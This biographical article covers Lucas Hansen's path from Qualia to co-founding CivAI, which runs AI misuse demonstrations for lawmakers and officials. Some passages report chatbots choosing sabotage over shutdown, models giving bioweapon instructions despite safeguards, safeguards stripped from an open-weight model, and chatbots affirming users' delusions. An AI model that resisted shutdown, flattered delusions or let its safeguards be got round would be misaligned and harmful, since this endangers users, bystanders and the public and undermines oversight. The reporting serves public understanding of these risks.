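# Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI

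## From Stanford and Qualia to founding CivAI

Lucas Hansen is a software engineer. In 2015 he co-founded Qualia, a San Francisco company that makes software for completing home sales. In 2023 he and Siddharth Hiregowdara, a colleague from Qualia, founded the Civic AI Security Program, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known as CivAI. It is unrelated to Civitai, a site for sharing image models. CivAI writes working software that shows what artificial intelligence can do, and its staff run that software live for officials, lawmakers and civil society groups.

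Much of what CivAI shows involves generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. People can use it to make deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos of a real person doing or saying something they did not. They can also use it for phishing, which means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to obtain money, passwords or access. A convincing phishing message to one particular person used to take an hour of research and writing, but a chatbot can draft one in seconds.

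Most public information about Hansen's career before CivAI comes from company profiles, some of which contradict each other, and one long interview with a co-founder.

### Education

The only account of Hansen's education is a line in *Qualia*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. It describes Hansen as a Stanford graduate and former undergraduate researcher at "Rosenberg Lab", but doesn't give a degree subject or any years.

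The lab is presumably the one of that name at Stanford. Bioinformatics Online's *Rosenberg lab* describes its research as addressing mathematical, statistical and computational problems in evolutionary biology and human genetics. Much of the work involves counting, for instance the different shapes that an evolutionary tree can take, and one paper with an undergraduate co-author links such trees to knockout sports tournaments. The Rosenberg lab's *Undergraduate research* page lists the papers that undergraduates worked on from 2008 to 2025, and Hansen is not among the authors. His absence is weak evidence about what he did there, since some students help a graduate student or postdoc with an existing project, sometimes for a single term. The post does suggest some quantitative training, because the lab expects its students to have experience and interest in a field such as mathematics, statistics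 or computer science.

HousingWire's *2017 Rising Stars* (2017) describes Joel Gottsegen, a Qualia co-founder, as having a Stanford degree in computer science, specialising in artificial intelligence. It is easy to mistake this for Hansen's degree, but none of the profiles credits Hansen with a degree in AI or any other named subject.

### Qualia

In an American home sale, a title company, or in some states a real estate lawyer, usually handles the last stage, called the closing. The title company opens a file and holds the buyer's deposit in escrow, as a neutral party, until both sides have done what they agreed to do. It searches the property records to confirm that the seller owns the house and that nobody else, such as an unpaid lender, has a claim on it. It orders whatever the sale needs from outside firms, collects the mortgage lender's papers, and works out who owes what to whom. After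 the parties sign and the money comes in, the title company pays it out and sends the deed for recording.

Qualia sells software that title companies use for this work. Its functions, as listed in Simplify's *Qualia*, closely follow the sequence: title and escrow tools, automated ordering of services, electronic signatures, accounting and reports. Lenders, agents, buyers and sellers work from the same record of the sale. Nate Baker, Qualia's chief executive and third co-founder, told SaaS Club, a podcast about software businesses, that the company began with the core accounting, workflow and documents and added the links between the parties later. Starting there made the product hard to sell, which Baker compared to opening a new bank and asking the first customer to send over all their money.

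Simplify also lists wire fraud detection, which is related to Hansen's later work. A criminal who knows that a sale is about to close can pose as the title company and send the buyer false bank details, a form of phishing that aims to steal the house deposit. According to Teal, a job-search site, no technology company had joined the Coalition to Stop Real Estate Wire Fraud before Qualia did. The reason Hansen has given for starting CivAI had to do with ChatGPT, not with Qualia's work on wire fraud.

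Baker, Gottsegen and Hansen founded Qualia in 2015. Baker was about 21 and had no background in real estate. Baker says the choice of industry came from a list of ten criteria for a durable software business, drawn up while Baker worked at the venture capital firm 8VC. The list left three candidates: software for life insurance brokers, for adjusting property and casualty claims, and for title companies. Baker called this an "entirely academic process" and advises other founders against it. The three started building before they had talked to customers, and Baker estimates that this wasted three or four months.

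Hansen appears once in Baker's account, at the end of that stretch. In about July 2015, an investor told Hansen to wear a Stanford sweatshirt to an industry conference. Baker recalls that within minutes a man came over, asked about Stanford and offered to be a customer. The man ran a real estate law firm and title business near Andover, Massachusetts, and Baker also describes him as a state senator. He later invested in Qualia, and for about two years its staff took turns living in his basement to learn the trade. When his existing software supplier found out, it cut him off and mailed him his data on a thumb drive. Qualia had not yet built the title or escrow features of its software. Baker remembers the scramble that followed as the most productive month in the company's history.

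Baker told this story about a decade later, to an audience of founders. It places Hansen at Qualia from the start, meeting customers as well as writing software. Baker's account doesn't include what Hansen was in charge of, and the profiles disagree about that. Teal gives Hansen's title as "Co-founder & CTO", or chief technology officer. Altss' *Qualia Labs*, an entry in a company database, lists Gottsegen as CTO and calls Hansen simply a co-founder, as Welcome to the Jungle does. Altss is less reliable, because it also dates Qualia's founding to 2012, three years too early. HousingWire described Gottsegen as leading product development in 2017, and Baker remembers Gottsegen on the road with the product team. If Gottsegen ran the product, Hansen is more likely than Gottsegen to have run the technology, though Teal doesn't give dates for Hansen's title.

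HousingWire reported in 2017 that Qualia's founders had raised $10 million, built a team of 50 and taken the product into 30 states, all in less than two years. Parsers VC, a database of venture investments, records later rounds of $33 million in March 2018, $55 million in November 2019 and $65 million in December 2020. Menlo Ventures says it first invested in the 2018 round. Welcome to the Jungle lists a further $40 million in April 2021 and puts the total at $211.6 million. These amounts, including the early $10 million, add up to $203 million, so the total looks about right.

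Qualia's *Nate Baker*, a biography on the company's own site, puts the company's valuation at over $1 billion but gives no date. TexAu's *Qualia*, a software vendor's profile, dates the $1 billion valuation to December 2020. The source is weak, but the date is plausible because Qualia raised its $65 million round that month, and investors would have had to put a price on the company. A company description on Product Marketing Alliance's job board says that Qualia processes more than 15% of all US real estate transactions and that all three founders received Forbes 30 Under 30 awards. By the time of the SaaS Club interview, Baker was citing about 600 staff and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

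None of the profiles or interviews gives a date for the end of Hansen's daily work at Qualia, so it is unclear how much of this growth happened while Hansen still worked there. Several profiles list Hansen among the company's leaders without dates, and Altss lists Hansen as still involved, though that entry may not be reliable. The founding of CivAI makes 2023 the natural guess, but founders often step back from a company well before they start something else, and some stay partly involved afterwards.

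### The decision to start CivAI

Hansen and Hiregowdara met at Qualia. Hiregowdara had studied computer science at Dartmouth and, according to CivAI, held several product management and engineering jobs at Qualia.

Hansen explained the move from property software to AI in an interview for *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, published in May 2025 by Pluribus News, a site covering state politics. He said the two founders "had always thought that AI would be incredibly consequential". He called OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 "a wake-up call" and concluded that AI's effects would arrive "in the next couple of years".

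On this account, the pair already believed that AI mattered but had kept working in real estate software. ChatGPT changed their estimate of the timing. They now expected AI to become a problem within the next few years rather than in some later decade, and that made it worth changing jobs for. Hansen also told Pluribus News that the two were "quite concerned about negative outcomes", and the harms the article then describes are fraud and disinformation.

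The "always" is hard to check because it is a recollection from two and a half years after the event, and nothing in the profiles of Qualia connects Hansen with AI. The rest of the account fits the dates well enough. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, CivAI followed in 2023, and the trade press was writing about CivAI by January 2024.

Neither founder had a record in AI research or in government. They had spent years building software for people who wanted to get through a complicated job and did not care about software, which was decent preparation for explaining AI to county officials. CivAI contrasts its interactive software with "research papers and abstract discussion". It has stayed small, and Fast Forward, which runs a job board for nonprofits, lists it with one to ten employees. CivAI is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, and its About page names no funders.

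### First work for state and local governments

CivAI's audience was narrower at first than it later became. In January 2024, GovTech, a news site for state and local government, ran an article about the new nonprofit. Public Personnel Law (2024), a blog that relayed GovTech's summary, described CivAI as creating a toolkit to help state and local leaders address the risks of generative AI as they began to use it. The concern was what might go wrong when a government office itself adopts an AI system, which is a different subject from deepfakes and phishing.

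The toolkit built on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops technical standards. NIST had published an AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. According to a NIST slide presentation, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, many bodies had issued principles for AI, but these were too high-level for the people who had to carry them out, and the framework was meant to turn them into concrete targets and actions. The slides also describe this as difficult in practice, because risk is hard to measure and organisations differ in how much of it they will tolerate.

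Even the NIST framework is fairly abstract for a city with a two-person IT department. The State of Oregon's *Interim AI Guidelines* base their rules for state agencies on the framework's core principles, but warn that these are general-purpose guidelines and that specific areas will need more detailed guidance. CivAI meant its GenAI Toolkit to provide that kind of detail. In spring 2024, CivAI's *Press* page described the toolkit as concrete steps of risk analysis that a government body can take when it adopts a generative AI system. The page did not name any government that had used it, so the toolkit is better evidence of what the founders intended than of what they changed.

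The same page shows two other projects under way. One was a newsletter "for Concretely Understanding AI", with an issue on a new OpenAI image generator, an executive order in California and a deepfake scam on TikTok. The other was a set of demonstrations of AI-powered cyberattacks, from phishing emails tailored to one recipient to deepfakes made on the spot. CivAI later took the work that began with these demonstrations to legislatures and election offices.

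On 8 February 2024, CivAI (2024) announced that it was a founding member of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium. NIST had set up the consortium under its new US AI Safety Institute to support safe and trustworthy AI systems and prepare for future standards. Its members included Fortune 500 companies, university teams, nonprofits, state and local governments and federal agencies. CivAI offered its experience in making interactive teaching material and in putting AI guidance into practice for state and local governments, as with the toolkit.

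In the statement he supplied for the organisation, Hansen expressed "tremendous respect" for NIST's work on AI safety and security, and promised that CivAI would work to ensure "state and local governments have the tools and guidance they need" to deal with the effects of AI. The language is ordinary for a press release, but this is among his earliest public statements on AI. It is entirely about helping governments cope, with no criticism of AI companies or call for regulation. The release dates from the start of the consortium's work, so it does not cover what CivAI went on to contribute.

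In that release, CivAI described itself as a nonprofit dedicated to preparing state and local governments for AI security risks. On its About page, CivAI now describes itself as educating the public through live demonstrations, and it no longer mentions the toolkit. Others have continued the work with local government. In March 2026, Connor Heaton of CivAI and Christopher Jordan of the National League of Cities, an association of American municipalities, published CivAI's *AI in Local Government*. *AI in Local Government* gives city offices advice similar in spirit to the toolkit's: write an AI policy first, train the staff, and keep an inventory of the AI already embedded in the tools the office uses.

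## The demonstrations shown to lawmakers and officials

CivAI writes software instead of papers because it thinks people believe what they can try for themselves. On its About page, CivAI calls its demonstrations a new kind of evidence, "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". A legislator who hears their own voice giving a speech they never gave doesn't have to take a writer's word that AI can clone voices. CivAI hopes that people who have tried its demonstrations will make better decisions about AI, and it wants those decisions to hold developers responsible for the harm they cause others.

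Demonstrations work best when viewers can judge the result. People know their own faces and voices, so they can judge for themselves whether a deepfake of them is convincing. They are much less able to judge CivAI's later demonstration about biological weapons, because hardly anyone in a congressional office can tell correct laboratory instructions from wrong ones.

CivAI makes some demonstrations for the public and others for particular audiences. In July 2024, it released the Deepfake Sandbox, which lets people make a deepfake of themselves in about five seconds. In August 2025, it released a game in which the player talks aloud to AI characters. Other public demonstrations show chatbots choosing sabotage over being shut down. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) recommended sharing these with friends and family who know little about technology.

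CivAI's demonstrations for particular audiences can go further than its public ones, using a real person's details or material that CivAI considers too dangerous to release. According to Pluribus News, by May 2025 these audiences had included NIST staff, a multistate group of lawmakers studying AI regulation, police officials from the Washington area and the American Association of Retired Persons.

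### Testimony in Texas

The most detailed public account of a CivAI demonstration is in the Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024). The speaker of the Texas House set up a select committee on AI at the start of April 2024, and the committee held its first hearing on 29 April. Pluribus News later wrote that "they", meaning both founders, had testified, but the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) lists only Hansen for CivAI, as the sole witness on the dangers of AI.

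Hansen asked the committee to think of a cybercriminal, or a foreign state meddling in an election, as a small business whose product is the scam. Such a business grows when its costs fall. A foreign operation, for instance, used to be limited by the number of people who could sound fluent in English. Free or very cheap AI tools remove that limit and much of the other work, so Hansen expected scams to multiply. He said that "even just six months ago it wasn't this easy."

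He then ran some of the tools. He had ChatGPT write a phishing email tailored to the committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, using his LinkedIn page. He showed that ChatGPT could write an entire fake news article in the style of a popular online publication from a handful of words. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could make pictures of a person in situations that never happened from a single headshot, and ElevenLabs, a voice service, could clone a voice from a YouTube video.

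Politicians, from county commissioners to senators, can't easily keep any of this raw material private, because a professional biography, a portrait and some recorded speeches are part of the job. The committee noted in its summary that this kind of manipulation can be "hyper-localized". A false story about a county race may reach voters before any reporter checks it.

The committee already had some experience with AI. It had cloned its members' voices from public recordings and used the clones to deliver introductory remarks. It also used a language model to summarise the hearing, with people editing the result, so its paraphrases of Hansen should be read with some care. One passage concerns "the bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods relying on more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. The committee explains the phrase correctly but then applies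 it to AI taking over the work of artists, lawyers and teachers, which is a different matter. It is hard to tell whether that connection came from Hansen or from the summary.

The committee listed eight recommendations under Hansen's name, including a ban on deepfakes made without the subject's consent. It wrote in its introduction that including a recommendation did not mean the committee endorsed it.

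### Election officials in 2024

The demonstrations drew a good deal of press coverage during the 2024 elections, and CivAI lists it on its website. In April CivAI showed Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission, an elections oversight body, how easily AI generates misinformation. In May the Boston broadcaster GBH covered the Massachusetts legislature's debate on campaign deepfakes and included a fake headline made by CivAI, "Massachusetts Aide Fired for Leaking Sensitive Data to China". Scripps News had itself deepfaked for a national feature in August. CBS News Bay Area covered CivAI's work in September, and ABC News covered it in October in a story about state election officials' worries. CivAI also lists testimony to the Texas Senate that September. The list is a fair guide to where the demonstrations appeared, but because CivAI compiled it to advertise its coverage, it is poor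 evidence of how audiences received them.

Arizona went further than the others because state staff ran the demonstration themselves. In May 2024, Arizona election officials and journalists saw CivAI's demonstrations, according to coverage of an exercise in which the journalists played election officials for a day. CivAI also shared its training tool with Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, whose office oversees elections. Moore told Pluribus News that he had given the demonstration to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties and to three or four of his office's counterparts in other states.

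Moore said "a lot more people" now tell his office that they "really get it". He attributed this to the personal element: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you."

Moore's opinion deserves more weight than most because security is his job and he thought the demonstration useful enough to repeat in county after county. His "a lot more" also implies a comparison with some other way of explaining the problem. But this is his impression, without numbers, of what people said at the time, and an official who sincerely "gets it" can still act on a phone call from a cloned voice six months later.

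### The Sacramento event

By 2025 the demonstrations were also being shown outside the United States. Pluribus News reported, without giving details, that the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, featured one that February. According to CivAI, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, showed its voice game at a summit in the Vatican in September.

In May 2025, CivAI presented its demonstrations in Sacramento to legislative staff, who do much of the reading and drafting behind a bill. Common Cause California and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy sponsored the event, and Pluribus News covered it at some length.

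CivAI used much the same method as in Texas a year earlier. It fed public information about a person, for example from LinkedIn, into publicly available AI tools, which produced phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and news articles that showed the person in an unflattering or scandalous light. These are more dangerous together than alone, because a reader who doubts a scandalous article may look for confirmation, and a matching picture or recording would seem to provide it.

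Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, agreed to be the subject. He was a technology entrepreneur and sat on the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CivAI cloned his voice and image, and he called the results "strikingly accurate".

Another CivAI demonstration, which needed no deepfake, showed how AI could generate news stories and tweets reporting that polling stations were closing on election day because of threats. A fake closure only has to keep voters at home for a few hours, whereas a fake scandal has to change their minds about a candidate. A correction the next morning would be too late to help. The story is also believable, because a real threat might well close a polling station. Election offices can prepare, though, by telling voters in advance where they will announce any real closure.

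Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the presentation was "a wake-up call for policymakers" and showed regulation "falling far behind" the development of AI. This was a strong endorsement, but a legislator with his background who volunteered for such an event was probably not a sceptic beforehand. The staff in the audience could have given better evidence of whether the demonstration changed any minds, but Pluribus News did not quote any of them.

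### The private biosecurity demonstration

Pluribus News also mentioned a newer demonstration of how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* gave a fuller account, based on its reporter watching Hansen run a similar app on a laptop in late 2025. The app showed older AI models appearing to give dangerous biological instructions despite their safeguards.

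CivAI has not released the app to the public. When TIME wrote about it, CivAI had shown it privately about two dozen times in Washington, to the offices of lawmakers, national security officials and congressional committees. TIME called the app "a new lobbying tool", although CivAI does not pitch specific laws to the people it briefs.

Hiregowdara described to TIME one of these meetings, with senior staff on the national security and intelligence side of a congressional office. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told the same staff that the company had guardrails against this kind of behaviour. "They were shocked," Hiregowdara said. He is the only source for this account, and he named neither the office nor the company. The lobbyists may also have been referring to their newest models, while CivAI was showing older ones.

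TIME's reporter, who was not a biologist, acknowledged having no way to confirm that the instructions would work. Google, which made one of the models, said that it did not allow such use and could not verify the accuracy of research it had been unable to review. It added that someone with expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should assess the output. Hiregowdara replied that CivAI had already had independent experts in biology and virology review the output, and that they had found the steps "by and large correct".

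TIME did not name those experts, and CivAI can hardly publish the instructions for others to check. Outsiders therefore have to rely on CivAI's word, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Staff members at the private showings could see that the model had answered, but they had to take it on trust that the answer was right.

Even correct instructions might not be enough for a beginner to succeed. Anthropic, which made another of the models, had tested this in what it calls uplift trials, in which independent experts assess how much a model could help a novice create a dangerous pathogen. In those trials, its model fell below the threshold for danger. Hiregowdara disagreed with the assumption behind such reassurances, that AI lacks the practical knowledge people pick up in a laboratory, and said that AI was very helpful there.

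Anthropic's result and the verdict of CivAI's experts can both be true, because accurate steps can still leave a beginner stuck. Anthropic has the better evidence on how much danger the model posed, since its trials examined how much help a novice would get, while CivAI's reviewers checked whether the text was correct. However, Anthropic has an interest in the outcome and set the threshold itself.

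CivAI has a stronger case about the safeguards. They are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so they have failed if it answers, even if its biology is poor. This failure also shocked the congressional staff, who had heard that the safeguards prevented such answers.

It is less clear how far the demonstration applies to newer models. TIME noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had since tightened the safeguards on their latest, more powerful models, making them harder to bypass. Hiregowdara had told Pluribus News that he wanted policy to reflect "the actual present state of the technology", and a demonstration on older models only partly serves that aim. However, Hansen could still use the older models, and better safeguards on their successors did not change that. The broader concern has also outlasted those models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots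 in test despite safeguards* (2026) covered a test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress.

### Evidence that the demonstrations work

CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023. Those for civil society groups covered cyber risks, deepfakes and fraud against the elderly, while those for government covered subjects such as elections and biological risks. The evidence of what the briefings achieved is testimonial. Lowenthal and Moore praised the demonstrations, and Hiregowdara described how one group of staff reacted. None of them compared officials who had seen a demonstration with officials who had read a memo on the same subject, or asked officials months later what they had done differently.

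The Texas interim report is an official text that describes Hansen's demonstration at length, but committees are expected to summarise their witnesses. A law that cited a demonstration would be firmer evidence of influence. CivAI also says that a California lawmaker, whom it doesn't name, cited its deepfake demonstration in a *New York Times* article of 22 May 2025 about deepfake laws. The article came out about a week after the Sacramento event, so the lawmaker may well have heard about the demonstration there. The citation would show that the demonstration had become a useful example in an argument, which is some influence, but much less than changing a vote.

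Even a deepfake law passed soon after a briefing would be hard to credit to CivAI, because many legislatures were already passing such laws. In 2019, four years before CivAI existed, Texas outlawed deceptive political deepfake videos close to an election. In May 2025, Montana became the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen reported by Pluribus News. By then, more than half the states had passed laws on intimate deepfakes, and President Trump signed a federal one that month.

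An effect might be easier to find in smaller decisions, such as how a county election office checks a caller's identity. Officials in all 15 Arizona counties have seen the demonstration, and asking each election office whether it has changed its checks would take an afternoon.

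## Hansen's public statements and present role at CivAI

At briefings Hansen mostly runs software and lets people react, but in newspapers and on the radio he has had to argue. Starting in mid-2025, his subjects widened beyond fakes and scams to include chatbots, jobs and military AI.

### Pollution of the information ecosystem

In June 2025, the *New York Times* published *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy*, a report on election interference around the world. Hansen said in the article that AI's "pollution of the information ecosystem" was corrosive to society. CivAI repeats the quoted phrase in its list of press coverage.

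This complaint is broader than the one he makes with a deepfake of a legislator, because pollution, unlike a single fake, does harm even when nobody is fooled. People who have seen enough good fakes begin to doubt genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. CivAI later made similar points to the press. In October 2025, after OpenAI released its Sora video app, CivAI warned that a video no longer reliably proves that something happened. In February 2026, it predicted that within a year viewers might be unable to tell from a video's content alone whether AI had made it.

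It is hard to hold anyone liable for this damage, because it is spread thinly across everyone who follows the news and comes from thousands of people using many companies' tools. Hansen's next argument was about chatbots that harm their users, where there is one company, one user and usually a written record of the conversation.

### Chatbot psychosis and company liability

The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses "AI psychosis", also known as chatbot psychosis, for cases in which heavy chatbot use is associated with new or worsening delusions. The term is not a clinical diagnosis. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the problem to the agreeable, imaginative, persuasive and tireless qualities that make chatbots useful for brainstorming. A chatbot can keep agreeing with a strange suspicion when a friend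 might argue, change the subject or phone a relative.

Hansen wrote about this in early October 2025 in the *Wall Street Journal* op-ed "I Need a Chatbot That Won't Drive Me Crazy". It opens with a man who believed that his 83-year-old mother was plotting to assassinate him. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that his vigilance was justified. The man later killed his mother and then himself. Hansen discussed the subject the next month on WGCU, a Florida public radio station, in *Chatbots contributing to what's being called AI Psychosis?* (2025).

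CivAI sums up the op-ed as an argument that AI psychosis is "a race to the bottom". The reasoning is that people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a company that makes its chatbot more willing to contradict them risks losing users to a rival. Every company can see the danger and still have a business reason to keep the flattery. Other people are harmed as a result, and some of them, like the mother in Hansen's opening case, may never have used the product.

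Hansen proposes making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause if they did not take adequate precautions. A careful company would then be at less of a disadvantage, because its careless rivals would have to pay damages. His rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful it was. Under Hansen's rule, a company that had trained its chatbot to challenge delusions, and had tested whether the training worked, might owe nothing even if a user came to harm.

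Families are already trying to get courts to apply something like Hansen's rule. Yang and Young's PBS report, *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, covers a wrongful death suit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. According to WGCU, such cases rely on traditional product liability and negligence law, so Hansen's rule might not need a new statute.

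The most serious difficulty is causation, because to win, a family has to show that the chatbot caused the harm or made it worse, and that better precautions would have prevented it. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, but wrote that it remains unclear how many of the cases in the media are new illness and how many are an existing illness getting worse. The illness could also lead to more chatbot use, since someone becoming paranoid may withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot.

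The number of people who use chatbots makes it harder to establish that one caused a crisis. Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* cites OpenAI data showing that as many as a million users a week have ChatGPT conversations that include signs of suicidal planning, and that a smaller number show signs of mania, delusions or paranoia. Many people in crisis will have recently used a product that popular, whether or not it contributed. But the same figures help Hansen's case, because a company that knows roughly how many of its users are in trouble can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

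The op-ed's subtitle describes chatbots as "pushing naive users toward acts of violence and self-harm", a stronger causal claim than the doctors make. Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so the wording may not be Hansen's. He discussed the subject again that December in WGCU's *The concerning rise of "AI Psychosis"* (2025). CivAI's summary of the interview suggests that the problem may be vastly underreported. That is possible but hard to check, because AI psychosis isn't a diagnosis and nobody routinely counts cases.

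Doubts about causation weaken individual lawsuits more than the rule itself. Courts already deal with victims who were ill beforehand, and a defendant can be liable for making an illness worse. Chat logs can show whether a chatbot endorsed a delusion, and company records can show what the company had done to prevent that, but neither can show what the man in the op-ed would have done without ChatGPT.

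Other critics worry about the cost of lawsuits. Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen, a Denver lawyer who is not the CivAI co-founder, published *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* within days of the op-ed. According to the press release, listed on the Progressive Policy Institute's *Josh Hansen* page, private AI lawsuits threaten innovation and states should reject "litigation for profit". Lucas Hansen's condition partly answers this objection by protecting careful companies, but only if they know in advance what counts as adequate. Without an agreed standard, they would have to learn this from successive verdicts, and a nervous company might make its chatbot refuse to talk to distressed people at all.

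### Entry-level work

Hansen was more cautious about jobs. In December 2025, he told a reporter at S&P Global that AI could already do many of the tasks in entry-level jobs, but that the effects were only starting to appear (Scheid, 2025). "It takes time for the technology to diffuse," he said, and applying it still took "some level of specialized knowledge". On this view, much of the delay comes from employers who haven't learned to use the models, and it will shrink as they learn.

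He also suggested that entry-level jobs that need little context or background knowledge are the most exposed. Remote jobs are also more exposed, as are jobs in which most communication is internal, because staff there can work around the technology's weaknesses.

Economists in the same article were less sure that AI was responsible. Monthly hiring in the American information sector, which includes technology, fell by nearly 44% between January 2022 and October 2025. Laura Ullrich of the jobs site Indeed did not think AI was replacing many workers yet, and suggested that companies' huge investments in AI might be displacing hiring. Daniel Zhao of the employer-review site Glassdoor thought a sluggish market explained more of young people's trouble. Ullrich's explanation is easy to confuse with Hansen's, because hiring figures would show fewer juniors hired whether a company had spent the money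 on AI or was using AI to do the juniors' work.

Later evidence fits Hansen's view of who would feel the effects first. Amherst College's careers office, the Loeb Center, summarised a study in *AI is having 'a significant and disproportionate' effect on young workers' job prospects* (2026). The study found a 13% fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed roles between 2022 and 2026. Employers had mostly stopped creating new jobs but had not cut existing ones. This still doesn't distinguish between Hansen's explanation and Ullrich's. In March 2026, CivAI expected AI to automate jobs on a very large scale but thought this had most likely not begun.

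### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Hansen commented on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose targets without human intervention. On 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon's threat to blacklist Anthropic* quoted Hansen on what removing Claude's guardrails would involve.

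Hansen said that Anthropic trains Claude from the start to have the personality it considers safest, so nobody can simply switch off the guardrails. He said removing them would take an entirely different training process, and running two processes for every release would be so expensive that Anthropic would probably have to change all versions of Claude, including those the public uses. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, also includes commitments about what Anthropic won't ask Claude to do. Hansen said breaking them could significantly affect the behaviour of every later version.

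The claim about training is open to doubt. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that when anyone can download a model's internal parameters, people can sometimes remove its safeguards in minutes. In its example, Andrew Yoon, CivAI's director of research, asked a Chinese model altered in this way for help in starting a pandemic and got an answer. If outsiders can do that, Anthropic could presumably stop Claude refusing certain requests without training a second model from scratch. Hansen's point about side effects is stronger, since a crude alteration may change other behaviour as well, and an army needs a reliable model. Part of the dispute was also about terms of use, which a company can rewrite without changing the model.

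### Education and advocacy

During the Pentagon dispute, Hansen explained a technology but made no recommendations in his quoted remarks. This is consistent with how CivAI has described its work with officials. In May 2025, Pluribus News reported that he and Hiregowdara "do not pitch lawmakers on specific public policy solutions" and wanted to give them a "foundational education". CivAI reportedly supports bipartisan regulation of AI in general but takes no position on particular bills.

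Five months later, the op-ed argued for a legal rule. That same month, CivAI told NBC News that the United States needs an independent regulator to make sure AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. TIME called CivAI's biosecurity app a lobbying tool, and an app that shows safeguards failing does strengthen the case for some policies over others, even if the presenter never mentions a policy. The recommendations that the Texas House committee published under Hansen's name in 2024 are the hardest to reconcile with the founders' account, because he was addressing lawmakers.

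In the founders' defence, their statement was about what they tell lawmakers, and Hansen wrote the op-ed for newspaper readers. Courts could also apply the principle of liability for inadequate precautions under existing law, and a legislator could accept that principle and still vote either way on a given bill. "Lobbying tool" was TIME's phrase, and its account of the Washington meetings doesn't describe anyone asking for a vote. In Texas, Hansen was a witness before a committee that was collecting recommendations, which is different from bringing his own proposal.

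The defence works for the briefings, with Texas as a partial exception, but less well for CivAI as a whole, which has since moved further into policy. In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published another CivAI op-ed, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", which argued for policies to reduce the risks of powerful open-weight models. By October, CivAI was advertising for a policy director and a policy analyst to research "policy solutions". Pluribus News had used almost the same words to describe what the founders did not pitch. CivAI can still keep proposals out of its demonstrations, but the officials who attend should know that CivAI wants AI companies regulated.

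### Hansen's role in 2026

Press descriptions of Hansen's job vary. WGCU called him a co-founder of CivAI in November 2025 and its chief executive on 24 December. TIME called him a co-founder in January 2026, as did DefenseScoop on 27 February. Someone who has left an organization can still be called its co-founder, so the title is little evidence of his current job, but he was clearly still speaking publicly under CivAI's name in February.

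By 23 June 2026, CivAI's About page listed Hiregowdara as chief executive. On 2 December, it listed a leadership team of three that did not include Hansen: Hiregowdara as chief executive and co-founder, Elliot Lewis as chief of staff and Andrew Yoon as head of research. If WGCU was right to call Hansen chief executive in December 2025, he handed over the job by the following June. If the station mixed up the titles, Hiregowdara may have been chief executive for longer.

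Other people have spoken for CivAI since February. In May, BizRepublic ran a story by the news agency AFP that quoted Yoon on AI-made political influencers. Hiregowdara appeared on an AARP podcast in July. That autumn, CivAI commented on subjects including AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, but its press list credits these comments only to "CivAI". The list also doesn't name the author of the August op-ed. The headline of an NBC interview from 14 September calls the guest an "AI researcher", which would fit Yoon better than Hansen, but this is weak evidence.

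Hansen had probably stepped back from running CivAI by December 2026. The leadership page doesn't list him, and an organisation that small would normally include a co-founder who was helping to run it. It is unclear whether he still works there. None of CivAI's own releases on its press page announces a departure or a new chief executive, and he could have joined the board, gone back to writing software or taken leave.
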